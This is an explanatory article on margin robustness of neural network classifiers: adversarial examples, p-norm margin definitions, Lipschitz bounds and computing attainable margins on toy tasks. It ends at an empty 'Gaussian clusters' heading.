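# Margin robustness of neural network classifiers: defining it, measuring it in small models, and testing claims with toy tasks

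## Background: classifiers, decision boundaries and adversarial examples

A classifier is a function that gives each input one label from a fixed list. For example, it might sort images of handwritten digits into the classes 0 to 9, or points in the plane into "inside" and "outside". A classifier is robust at margin ε on a data point if it gives the correct label to that point and to every input within distance ε of it. Neural networks that label ordinary test data very accurately often fail this stronger condition, even at distances too small for a person to notice. Researchers can measure the largest ε at which a classifier is robust on a point exactly in small networks with artificial data, but in large networks they can usually only find upper and lower bounds.

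### From input to label

An input to a neural network is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in an image. The network passes this list through a series of layers. Berzal (2026), in *DL101 The Representation Capability of Neural Network Models*, writes one layer as σ(Wx + b). The layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, adds a list of biases b, and applies a function σ, called the activation, to each entry of the result. Each number this produces is the output of one neuron. In a ReLU network, the activation is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

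The last layer usually has no activation function. It produces one raw score, called a logit, for each class, and the predicted label is the class with the largest logit.

The weights and biases start as random numbers, and training adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that is large when the network's outputs are wrong. Computing the loss for classification usually starts with the softmax function, which turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. The loss is then minus the natural logarithm of the probability of the correct class. Suppose a network with two classes outputs logits of 2 and 0. Softmax gives the first class a probability of 0.88, so the loss is 0.13 if the first class is correct and 2.13 if the second is.

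At each step, gradient descent computes how fast the average loss over the training points would change with each weight and bias, then moves each of them slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. A training run repeats this step thousands or millions of times. The loss depends only on the network's outputs at the training points, so two networks can reach the same loss and still give very different outputs a short distance from those points.

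### Regions and boundaries

The geometry of ReLU networks makes this difference visible. A neuron in the first hidden layer outputs zero on one side of a hyperplane (a straight line when the input is two-dimensional) and a linear function of the input on the other side. The network as a whole is therefore piecewise linear, and its slope changes where neurons switch on or off.

A very small case shows how the patches produce a decision boundary, the set of inputs at which the predicted label changes. In the exclusive-or problem (XOR), the points (0, 0) and (1, 1) belong to class A, and (1, 0) and (0, 1) belong to class B. No single straight line separates the two classes, but two hidden neurons are enough:

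- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- s = h₁ − 2h₂ − ½

Here s is the logit of class B minus the logit of class A, so the label is B wherever s is positive. Where x₁ + x₂ is below 0, both neurons are off and s stays at −½. As the sum increases from 0 to 1, only the first neuron is on and s rises. Above 1, both are on and s falls. This splits the plane into three parallel bands, the same layout that *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) shows for a simple XOR network. The decision boundary is the two lines where s is zero, x₁ + x₂ = ½ and x₁ + x₂ = 1½, and the network labels all four points correctly.

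The pattern quickly becomes intricate as neurons are added. For a single hidden layer, *On the number of response regions of deep feed forward networks* (2013) reduces counting the regions to the old geometry problem of counting the pieces into which n hyperplanes cut a space. Three lines in general position cut the plane into seven. Gaines and Bi (2026), in *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, add one neuron in a second layer to this three-line case. Its fold bends each time it crosses one of the three lines, because its inputs have already passed through the first layer. The fold runs through six of the seven regions and splits each of them, which makes thirteen regions in all.

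The example network in *Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021), also with two inputs, has 91 regions inside a square. According to *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (2014), the number of regions a network can produce grows exponentially with its depth. Within each region the logits are linear, so the difference between two of them is also linear, and any boundary between those two classes is flat. These flat pieces join up from one region to the next. With a complete list of the regions, we could compute the distance from a data point to the boundary using routine geometry, but Gaines and Bi note that computing the full arrangement of regions is intractable for most networks.

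### Measuring distance

"Within distance ε" is defined only once we choose how to measure distance. Most work on robustness uses one of three p-norms, which assign a length to a change in the input. The 1-norm is the sum of the absolute changes to the coordinates. The 2-norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ∞-norm, or max norm, is the largest absolute change to any one coordinate. A move of 3 along one axis and 4 along another has length 7 in the 1-norm, 5 in the 2-norm and 4 in the ∞-norm.

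The set of all inputs within distance ε of a point is called a ball, whatever its shape. In the plane, the 1-norm ball is a diamond (a square rotated 45 degrees), the 2-norm ball is a disc, and the ∞-norm ball is a square with sides parallel to the axes. For the same ε, the diamond fits inside the disc, and the disc fits inside the square.

The choice of norm can change how robust a classifier appears. The input margin of a correctly classified point is the distance to the nearest input that gets another label. In the XOR network above, each of the four points has an input margin of 0.5 in the 1-norm, about 0.354 in the 2-norm and 0.25 in the ∞-norm. A cross formed by the lines x₁ = ½ and x₂ = ½ also separates the classes, and every point is 0.5 from it in all three norms. No classifier can give all four points a larger margin, since points of different classes lie only 1 apart. The XOR network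 therefore achieves the best possible margin in the 1-norm but only half of it in the ∞-norm.

These gaps between norms grow with the number of inputs. A colour image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 3,072 input values between 0 and 1. A change of 8/255 to every value has length of about 0.03 in the ∞-norm and about 1.74 in the 2-norm.

### The older idea: the margin of a support vector machine

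Researchers were measuring the distance between a decision boundary and the data long before they studied tiny adversarial changes to images. *Support-Vector Networks* (Cortes and Vapnik, 1995) describes what is now called the support vector machine. If one hyperplane can separate two classes, many usually can, and the method picks the one that leaves the widest gap between the classes. Cortes and Vapnik date the solution for this separable case to 1965.

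The hyperplane can be written as w·x + b = 0, with w and b scaled so that w·x + b equals +1 at the nearest points of one class and −1 at the nearest points of the other. The gap then has width 2/‖w‖ in the 2-norm, so the widest gap comes from the shortest w that keeps every training point on its own side of the gap. Finding it is a quadratic programming problem with a single solution. The points that touch the edge of the gap are the support vectors, and they alone determine the boundary. Cortes and Vapnik use "margin" for the whole gap, which is twice the distance from the boundary to the nearest point.

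They wanted a wide gap to improve accuracy on new data, not to resist deliberate interference. For separable data, the expected error rate on a test example is at most the expected number of support vectors divided by the number of training points. To draw curved boundaries, a support vector machine maps the inputs into a space with many more dimensions and separates them there. A wide gap in that space need not correspond to a wide gap between the original inputs.

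A neural network's decision boundary is bent in the original input space, and the ordinary training loss has no term for the width of any gap between the boundary and the training examples. Networks still did well on test data, so researchers had little reason to ask how close the boundary was to the examples.

### Adversarial examples

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input that lies very close to a correctly classified one but gets a different, wrong label. They framed the search for one as an optimisation problem, in which the goal is to find the smallest change to an image that makes the network give a chosen wrong label. Solving this exactly is hard, so they used an approximate search, which succeeded reliably. On some datasets, a person could not see the difference between the original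 and altered images. Random noise caused far fewer errors. Many of the altered images were also misclassified by other networks, including ones with a different design or different training data, so the errors were not specific to a single training run.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that adversarial examples arise because networks are too linear, whereas many people had at first blamed the extreme nonlinearity of deep networks. If every input to a linear score w·x changes by ε, upwards where its weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, all the small effects push the score the same way. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the score shifts by εmn. For 1,000 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.1, the shift is 1. If the signs of the changes are random instead, most of the effects cancel and the typical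 shift is about 0.03, so random noise is a poor test of robustness.

The same reasoning leads to an attack (a search for a nearby misclassified input) that takes little compute. The fast gradient sign method computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, rather than the weights as in training, and moves every input value by ε in the direction that raises the loss. For a linear two-class model, this is the worst possible change within the ∞-norm ball. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear model that classified handwritten 3s and 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. The attack raised the error rate to 99% with ε = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1.

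The linear account shows that high dimension and ordinary weights are enough to produce adversarial examples, but not that networks must have them. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a linear model cannot stay constant around each training point and still give different points different labels, whereas a network with a large enough hidden layer can represent such a function. However, as Berzal also stresses, the theorems on what networks can represent do not show whether gradient descent will find the right weights.

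The problem is still open more than a decade later. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) reports that a standard CIFAR-10 network labels 94.78% of unaltered test images correctly but has a robust accuracy of 0%. Robust accuracy is the share of test points on which a model is robust at margin ε. For CIFAR-10, the paper usually uses ε = 8/255 in the ∞-norm.

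Adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked inputs, makes the network considerably more robust, but it still classifies attacked inputs less accurately than unaltered ones. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists four strong adversarially trained networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Their accuracy ranges from 71.0% to 79.7% on unaltered images and from 42.2% to 62.3% under a standard set of attacks with ε = 4/255.

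### Why small models and artificial data

Figures like these don't show how much better a classifier could do. If a network labels 62% of images correctly under attack, some of the remaining errors may be ones that no classifier could avoid. Finding out how many requires a task in which the best possible result is known.

Synthetic data can provide a task whose labels and widest-margin boundary are known exactly. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and trained networks to classify which sphere a point lay on. A point's distance from the centre determines its label, so no example is mislabelled or ambiguous. The boundary that stays farthest from both spheres is a third sphere halfway between them. The experimenter can draw as many fresh points as needed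 and can make the task harder by adding dimensions. If the network is also small, a computer can find the exact input margin by checking every relevant case.

None of this holds for a large image model, because only human judgement can settle what a slightly altered photograph shows. Robust networks do not reproduce that judgement well. Reznik and colleagues generated images on which pairs of robust networks confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On the images generated from its pairings, each network matched individual people's choices about half the time, as guessing would. The majority choice of the other participants matched an individual's choice at least 85% of the time. A network can therefore give the same label throughout a ball around an image and still place its decision boundary where people would not.

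The best possible boundary for photographs is also unknown, since nobody can write down the set of all images of a cat. The exact margin is impractical to compute because finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, as Gilmer and colleagues note. This means that no known method solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the network. Nobody can check every point in a ball with thousands of dimensions either, so researchers run strong attacks and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. Salvatore and colleagues note that this count is only an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where the known ones failed.

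A toy task is a synthetic problem whose true labels follow from its construction. The experimenter first defines the margin, including the norm, then builds a toy task whose best possible margin is known and trains a network on it. An attack gives an upper bound on the network's input margin, because the margin can be no larger than the distance to any misclassified input the attack finds. A proof that the label cannot change within some radius gives a lower bound, and in a small enough network an exhaustive method gives the exact margin. Comparing network designs, or testing a general claim about why networks are fragile, is worthwhile only after these measurements. The last step is to repeat the measurements in larger networks, because a result from a few hundred neurons trained to separate two spheres may not carry over to photographs.

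## Choosing a definition of the margin

Papers on neural networks use "margin" to mean a distance between inputs, a difference between output scores, or a score difference divided by the size of the weights. Only the distance measures robustness directly, but it is the hardest to compute, so many papers report one of the other two instead. A network can have a large margin under one of those definitions even when its decision boundary lies very close to the data.

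### Distances and scores

Let f_j(x) be the logit of class j at input x, and let y be the correct class. The logit margin is the lead of the correct class over its closest rival:

m(x) = f_y(x) − (the largest f_j(x) among the other classes)

Apart from ties, the network labels x correctly exactly when m(x) is positive. The input margin is the length of the shortest change δ that removes this lead:

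d(x) = the smallest ‖δ‖ for which m(x + δ) ≤ 0

*MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) uses this definition and assigns a margin of zero to any point that the network already misclassifies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats both the norm and the radius as part of the robustness specification.

Computing m(x) takes one pass through the network, while computing d(x) exactly is impractical for large networks. Even so, *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification* (Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues, 2018) considers the input margin d(x) to be of more practical interest, because no change to x shorter than d(x) can flip the label.

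In the two-neuron XOR network, the logit margin can grow while the distance to the boundary stays the same. The network's score s is +½ or −½ at each of the four data points, so every logit margin is 0.5. Multiplying the weights and bias of the last layer by 10 raises every logit margin to 5, but s keeps its sign at every input, so the boundary doesn't move and each point is still about 0.354 from it in the 2-norm. The training loss falls from 0.474 to 0.007. Gradient descent can therefore reduce the loss and raise the logit margin just by making the weights larger.

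### Dividing out the size of the weights

The parameter-space margin removes this effect. Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, take the smallest logit margin on the training set and divide it by a power of the weights' length:

γ = (smallest m(x) over the training points) / ‖θ‖ᵏ

Here θ is the list of all the weights, ‖θ‖ is its 2-norm, and k is the number of layers in a ReLU network without biases. In such a network, multiplying every weight by c multiplies the logits by cᵏ, so the numerator and denominator scale by the same factor. A network with this scaling property is called homogeneous. The XOR network has biases and is not homogeneous, so the formula does not apply to it directly.

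The margins are easy to compare on a one-dimensional task from *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026). The training points are −1 and +1, with opposite labels, and the best possible input margin is 1, with the boundary at 0. The two-layer network ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) outputs x, so it achieves this input margin. Its smallest logit margin is 1, and its four weights are all +1 or −1, so ‖θ‖² = 4 and γ = 1/4. Doubling every weight raises the logit margin to 4 and ‖θ‖² to 16, which leaves γ unchanged.

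But suppose we double the first layer and halve the second. The network still computes x, with the same boundary and the same logits, yet ‖θ‖² is now 8.5 and γ drops to 0.118. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) raise this objection to parameter-dependent measures in *Understanding Nonlinear Implicit Bias via Region Counts in Input Space*, and note that it doesn't apply to the input margin. We also have to choose a norm for the weights. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (2022) defines one version with the Frobenius norm, the root of the sum of squared weights, and another with the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a weight matrix can stretch a vector.

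The parameter-space margin is still useful in theory because Lyu and Li proved results about how it changes during training. For fully connected ReLU networks, it also guarantees some robustness because, as Lyu and Li note, it is a lower bound on the 2-norm input margin. In the example, the input margin is 1, and the bound is 0.25 or 0.118, depending on how the weights are split between the layers.

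### The linear case and dual norms

For a linear classifier with score w·x + b, the input margin has an exact formula. A change δ shifts the score by w·δ. The dual norm of w is the largest shift that any change of length 1 can produce, so a change of length r shifts the score by at most r times the dual norm, and some change of that length achieves this. To reach the boundary the score has to shift by |w·x + b|. The distance is therefore

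d(x) = |w·x + b| / (dual norm of w)

Which norm is dual to which follows from asking how best to spend a change of length 1:

- In the ∞-norm every coordinate may move by 1, so the shifts add up to the sum of the absolute weights. The dual is the 1-norm.
- In the 1-norm the coordinates share a total movement of 1, and all of it should go to the coordinate with the largest weight. The dual is the ∞-norm.
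- In the 2-norm the best direction is along w itself, and the norm is its own dual.

The p-norm is dual to the q-norm when 1/p + 1/q = 1. For w = (3, 4), b = −5 and the data point x = (3, 4), the score is 9 + 16 − 5 = 20.

| Norm used for distance | Dual norm of w | Input margin | Nearest boundary point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1-norm | 4 | 20/4 = 5 | (3, −1) |
| 2-norm | 5 | 20/5 = 4 | (0.6, 0.8) |
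| ∞-norm | 7 | 20/7 ≈ 2.86 | (1/7, 8/7) |

The same point and classifier have three different margins, each with a different nearest error. Multiplying w and b by 10 changes none of them, since the factor cancels. The formula also explains the support vector machine's gap of 2/‖w‖, since points with scores of +1 and −1 lie 1/‖w‖ from the boundary on opposite sides.

A neural network is not linear, but it has a gradient at almost every input. Elsayed and colleagues therefore replace each logit by its tangent at x and apply the same formula, dividing the difference between two logits by the dual norm of the difference between their gradients. The estimate is exact if both logits stay linear up to the nearest boundary point. Otherwise it can be too large or too small. At the input (−1, −1), both hidden neurons of the XOR network are off and the gradients are zero, so the formula gives no finite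 distance, although the boundary is 1.77 away.

### From a score to a guaranteed distance

To get a robustness guarantee from the logit margin, we need a limit on how fast the logits can change with the input. A network has Lipschitz constant L if changing the input by δ never changes the logit vector by more than L‖δ‖, with both changes measured in the same p-norm. The smallest such L gives the strongest guarantee.

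The lead of class y over a rival j shrinks fastest when f_y falls and f_j rises. If the two changes together have p-norm at most L‖δ‖, the sum of their sizes is at most 2^(1/q) · L‖δ‖, where the q-norm is the dual. This worst case occurs when both logits move by the same amount. The label therefore cannot change while 2^(1/q) · L‖δ‖ is smaller than m(x), which means that

d(x) ≥ m(x) / (2^(1/q) · L)

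The factor 2^(1/q) is 1 for the 1-norm, √2 for the 2-norm and 2 for the ∞-norm. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a controlled Lipschitz constant, presents this inequality as its main result. Multiplying the last layer by 10 multiplies both m(x) and L by 10, so the guarantee stays the same. A logit margin provides no guarantee unless L is known. In some robustly trained networks, however, ordering data points by logit margin gives roughly the same order as ordering them by input margin, a property that *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) calls margin consistency.

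The inequality can be exact or very loose. With two classes it applies directly to the difference score s, without the factor of √2. In the XOR network, s has slope √2 in the 2-norm wherever it is not flat, so L = √2 and the guaranteed distance is 0.5/√2 ≈ 0.354, which is the true input margin. An easy way to find an L is to multiply the constants of the layers. The first layer has spectral norm 2, ReLU has constant 1, and the output layer has norm √5, so the product is about 4.47 and the guaranteed distance falls to 0.112, less than a third of the true one. The product is so large because it allows for the worst case, in which the direction the first layer stretches most is also the one the output layer responds to most strongly. In this network, the first layer moves both neurons by equal amounts, and the output weights of 1 and −2 largely cancel the movement.

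Even the smallest valid L can give a weak guarantee, because it is set by the steepest slope anywhere in the input space. If a score has slope 1 between a data point and the boundary but slope 100 in some remote region, the guarantee is a hundredth of the true distance. Using a single constant for all classes weakens the guarantee further, and *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization* (2023) tightens it by using a separate constant for each pair of classes. Brau and colleagues explain that attention layers, the core of today's language models, have no finite constant over all inputs, so the inequality gives no guarantee for them unless someone redesigns the layer or restricts the inputs.

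*Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (2022) shows that the Lipschitz bound is the best possible if only the network's Lipschitz constant is known. A better bound has to use more information about the network, and methods for computing a certified radius differ mainly in how much more they use.

### One number for a whole model

Each data point has its own input margin, and papers summarize these values in different ways. The table gives made-up input margins for two models on the same five test points.

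| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Point 1 | 0.28 | 0.05 |
| Point 2 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Point 3 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Point 4 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| Point 5 | 0.38 | 0.78 |
| Smallest margin | **0.28** | 0.05 |
| Mean margin | 0.32 | **0.42** |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.25 | **100%** | 60% |
| Robust accuracy at ε = 0.35 | 20% | **60%** |

Model A is better by the smallest margin and Model B by the mean. Robust accuracy favours either model, depending on ε.

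The smallest margin is the strictest summary and the closest to the margin used in support vector machines. It depends only on the points nearest the boundary, as *Adversarial Margin Maximization Networks* (2019) notes, so a single mislabelled or unusual point can reduce it to zero. It also depends on how many points the experimenter tests, since adding points can lower the minimum but never raise it. Comparing two models by their smallest margins is therefore fair only if both are tested on the same points.

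The mean margin uses every point, but it can rise when points that were already safe move further from the decision boundary. Ding and colleagues, who trained networks to increase the average margin, capped each point's contribution so that training would concentrate on the small margins.

Robust accuracy at ε is the fraction of points with an input margin above ε, regardless of how far above or below ε the margins are. Computing it for every ε gives the whole distribution of margins, which *Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed plotting as a curve. This curve also gives all the other summaries. The smallest margin is the value of ε at which robust accuracy first drops below 100%, and the mean margin is the area under the curve if misclassified points count as zero.

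The ranking of real models can also depend on the threshold. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, attacked small convolutional networks that other researchers had trained on CIFAR-10 with four robust training methods. In the ∞-norm, adversarial training had the lowest robust error of the four at ε = 1/255 (38%) but the highest at 8/255 (92%). A network trained on a robust loss function moved from third (43%) to first (73%). Because these figures come from attacks, the true errors may be higher. Risse and colleagues also proved that for any two disjoint sets of thresholds, there are a dataset and two classifiers such that one classifier has the lower robust error at every threshold in the first set and the other has it at every threshold in the second.

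They found a further problem with training for one threshold. On two image datasets, the curve of a network trained at ε = 0.1 changed slope at about 0.1. Training may have pushed the boundary just past the distance that the evaluation would check. They also surveyed 22 papers on adversarial robustness from three conferences in 2019 and 2020, and 12 of them reported a single threshold.

Changing the norm can also change the ranking of models, even linear ones. A linear classifier's margins in two norms differ only by a constant factor, the ratio of the two dual norms of w, so changing the norm stretches its curve without altering the shape. But this factor depends on the weights, so two classifiers' curves may cross in one norm and not in another.

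When a toy task's attainable margin is known, the smallest measured margin is the natural one to compare with it, because both describe the worst-placed point. The full curve then shows whether a poor result comes from one point or from most of them.

### Constant, correct, or true to the class

The definitions so far ask whether the network's label changes, and they take for granted what the right label is. Papers differ on this point. Let h(x) be the network's label for x, and c(x) the true class. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions by what they compare with h(x′), the label at a nearby input x′:

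- **The label stays constant.** An error is h(x′) ≠ h(x). The true class plays no part.
- **The label stays correct.** An error is h(x′) ≠ c(x), so every nearby input has to get the original point's true label.
- **The label follows the true class.** An error is h(x′) ≠ c(x′), so if the true class changes inside the ball, the network's label should change with it.

A definition of the margin that only requires the prediction to stay constant is too weak. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that is useless because it has the same output for every input, yet no change to the input can alter its prediction. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct, so they count a point towards robust accuracy only if its prediction is both stable and correct.

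Requiring the original label throughout the ball can be too strong. In the XOR task, balls of radius 0.6 around (0, 0) and (1, 0) overlap, and no classifier can give the shared inputs both labels. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues, 2019) describes a case where even the true function fails this requirement. A parity function outputs whether an odd number of chosen bits are 1, so flipping any chosen bit changes the true answer. If an adversary may flip one bit, the true function has a robust error of 100% by this standard. The paper's name for the requirement, "constant in the ball", is confusing because the requirement compares the network's label with the correct label for the original input.

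The choice of definition can change the measured margin severalfold. Diochnos and colleagues studied rules that output 1 when every bit in a chosen set is 1, with uniformly random bit strings as inputs. Suppose the true rule depends on 2 bits, and the learned rule requires those 2 and 18 others. Changing the learned rule's output takes 10 flips on average, because about half of its 20 bits start at 0, so it looks very robust by the constancy definition. But at most 3 flips produce an input that it gets wrong. Setting the 2 relevant bits to 1 makes the correct output 1, and the learned rule still outputs 0 unless the other 18 bits are all 1, in which case a third flip sets one of them to 0.

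On images, a network can make this error even when it has a formal guarantee of robustness. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) examined a network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For 87% of the test images, the network provably keeps the correct label under any change of up to 0.4 in the ∞-norm, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. The researchers altered digits within that limit to make them look like other digits. People gave a new label to 88% of the images altered by hand. The network agreed with the human labels on only 12% of these images, because it had learned to ignore changes that turn one digit into another.

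All three definitions agree when the network labels the original point correctly and the true class is the same throughout the ball. Requiring a correct label is the right standard as long as ε is smaller than the distance to the nearest input that belongs to another class. Nobody knows that distance for photographs, and *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that the comparison with c(x′) is usually impossible to measure because altered inputs have no labels. In a toy task where a rule gives c(x′) for every input, an experimenter can check that the ball is small enough before counting an error.

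### The share of a ball that is misclassified

Another family of definitions asks how many of the nearby inputs are errors, instead of how close the nearest one is. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, choose a probability distribution over inputs near x, such as the uniform distribution on a ball of radius ε, and define

I(x) = the probability that m(X) ≤ 0, for a random input X from that distribution

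Some researchers argue that the distance to the nearest error is a poor measure of how common errors are, and that a small risk is acceptable in many applications. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025) lists a looser standard, under which a point passes if the misclassified share of the ball around it is at most κ, a limit below one half.

This share is a probability, not an approximation to the input margin, which is a distance. Its value depends on both ε and the chosen distribution. It can also rank classifiers in the opposite order from the input margin. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (Baluta, Chua and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with two boundaries around the same point. The first has the larger input margin because it stays further from the point, but it also has the larger share of errors because it cuts off more than half of the ball. The second comes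 closer, but only with a thin spike.

The number of inputs also matters. If a linear classifier's boundary is at distance 0.5 from a data point, about 20% of the 2-norm ball of radius 1 around that point lies across the boundary when there are two inputs. With 100 inputs the share is below one in ten million, although the input margin is still 0.5. Almost all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to the plane through its centre parallel to the boundary, so a random change hardly ever moves far enough towards the boundary to cross it, whereas an adversary can choose to move in that direction.

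Such rare errors are hard to find by plain sampling. Webb and colleagues start from random inputs in the ball, keep those with the smallest logit margins, make varied copies of them, and repeat until some inputs cross the boundary. The product of the fractions kept at each round estimates the share of the ball that is misclassified. If one input in ten is kept in each of eight rounds, the estimate is 10⁻⁸. The procedure stops and returns zero once the estimate falls below a preset level, so the ball may still contain errors when the result is zero.

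The two requirements also differ in how much training data they need. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) identifies problems in which a classifier can be correct on all but a tiny share of nearby inputs with no more training data than ordinary learning needs, and with almost no loss of accuracy. Being correct on every nearby input can require an arbitrarily large amount of data.

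## Building a task whose best possible margin is known

The attainable margin of a task is the largest input margin any classifier could have on it. When there is a gap between the classes, this margin can be calculated from the separation, which is the smallest distance between two data points of different classes.

### Half the separation

If the separation is s, there are two points a and b of different classes that lie exactly s apart. Their midpoint is s/2 from each of them in any norm. The label a classifier gives the midpoint must differ from a's label or b's, so at least one of these points has an input margin of at most s/2. The smallest margin over all the data therefore can't exceed s/2 for any classifier.

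This holds for any classifier, however large or well trained. One of the two points can still have a larger margin if the other has a smaller one. The label has to change somewhere on the line from a to b, and the distances from there to a and b add up to s. If a has a margin of 0.9s, b can have a margin of at most 0.1s.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) proves that some classifier always reaches a margin of s/2, half the separation s. This classifier gives each input the label of the nearest class. Suppose an input lies less than s/2 from a data point x. Every point of another class is at least s from x, so by the triangle inequality it is more than s/2 from the input. The nearest class is therefore the class of x, so the classifier labels the input correctly.

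When ε is exactly s/2, the balls around a and b touch at an input equally far from both. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, point out that a continuous function whose output is the class number cannot be robust at this distance, since it would need two values at that input. Experiments should therefore use values of ε slightly below s/2.

### What the proof takes for granted

Unlike a real model, the classifier in the proof can draw a boundary of any shape and is constructed using every point of every class.

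A linear model cannot separate the XOR classes, so it cannot reach their attainable margin of 0.5. *Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) calls data linearly r-separable if some linear classifier is robust at radius r on every point. The largest such r is a fairer standard for a linear model than half the separation.

A neural network may fall short of the best possible margin because it is too narrow, so the experimenter should first check that a network of the chosen size can represent a boundary with the required margin. Kim and colleagues write the required margin as a fraction ρ of half the separation. For N points with d inputs each, they construct a dataset on which the first hidden layer needs at least ρ² min(N − 1, d) neurons when distances are measured in the 2-norm. With 101 points and 100 inputs, this means at least 25 neurons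 for half the attainable margin and 81 for nine-tenths of it. In the ∞-norm, some datasets of this size require all 100 neurons once ρ is above one half.

The model is also trained on only a sample of each class. A nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training point. *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* (2019) notes that its margin around the training points is half the separation. Its margin around new points depends on how densely the training points cover each class. In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) proved that if the attainable margin is r, nearest neighbour is robust at ε everywhere on every class when each point is within 2(r − ε) of a training point of its class. For r = 1 and ε = 0.8, that distance is 0.4. They model adversarial training as a method that is only certain to be correct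 within r of each training point, and such a method needs a training point within 0.2 of every point in the class.

The separation must be calculated from the classes themselves, because sampled points can be much farther apart. In the concentric-sphere task of Gilmer and colleagues, the spheres have radii of 1 and 1.3, so they are 0.3 apart and the attainable margin is 0.15. In 500 dimensions, two random points on different spheres are typically about 1.64 apart, because random directions in so many dimensions are almost perpendicular. Using half that distance would overstate the margin as 0.82. For photographs, only the sample is available. Yang and colleagues, who measured the separation of several image datasets, caution that their measurements do not establish that a perfect classifier exists for all the images the datasets represent.

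### When the inputs in between have labels

Half the separation can also overestimate the best possible margin. If the inputs between two data points have true labels of their own, a correct classifier may have to change its label closer to one of them than the midpoint.

*Comparing Complexities of Decision Boundaries for Robust Training* (Kienitz, Komendantskaya and Lones, 2022) defines a smaller radius, R*. For each training image, it takes the nearest images from another class, as many as an image has input values, and forms their convex hull, the set of all weighted averages of those images. R* is the shortest distance from any training image to such a hull. For example, suppose class A has a point at (0, 0.3) and class B has points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0). The A point is 1.04 from each B point, and half of that is 0.52. But the line segment between the two B points passes only 0.3 from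 the A point. If that segment belongs to B, no classifier can keep A's label out to 0.52 from the A point and also be correct on the segment.

They compared R* with half the minimum distance between training images of different classes, in the 2-norm:

| Dataset | Half the minimum distance | R* |
|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.788 | 0.255 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.375 | 0.578 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 0.799 | 0.906 |
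| MNIST | 1.199 | 1.654 |

R* is smaller on only two of these four benchmarks, although the abstract describes it as smaller on common benchmarks. The paper gives a second pair of values for SVHN, 1.003 and 0.525, and R* is again the smaller.

Whether R* is the true limit depends on what the averaged images show. On CIFAR-10, 132 of them are less than half the minimum distance from a training image. Most of those that Kienitz and colleagues inspected were heavily blurred and showed no clearly recognisable object. A classifier that keeps the original label on such an image isn't clearly wrong, and the nearest-class rule would keep every training label out to 1.375. R* is therefore the distance at which labels become doubtful, not a proved limit on the margin. In a toy task, the experimenter can settle the question by defining a rule that labels the inputs in between.

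### Two points

The simplest task has one point per class. If the points are at −1 and +1 on a line, the attainable margin is 1. The experimenter can set the distance between the points and where the pair lies. Shifting both points by the same amount leaves the attainable margin unchanged, but it can change the margin that training reaches.

In *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019) proved that training a linear classifier w·x + b by gradient descent on cross-entropy loss tends towards the smallest ‖w‖² + b² that still scores at least +1 on one class and at most −1 on the other. For points at (−1, 0) and (1, 0), that classifier's boundary is the vertical line halfway between them. If the points are moved to (9, 1) and (11, 1), the vertical boundary needs w = (1, 0) and b = −10, so ‖w‖² + b² is 101. A tilted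 boundary with w = (1, −5) and b = −5 gives the points the same scores, but ‖w‖² + b² is only 51. Training therefore tends towards the tilted boundary, whose margin is 0.196 instead of 1. Centring the data on the origin removes this effect from the two-point task.

### Gaussian clusters

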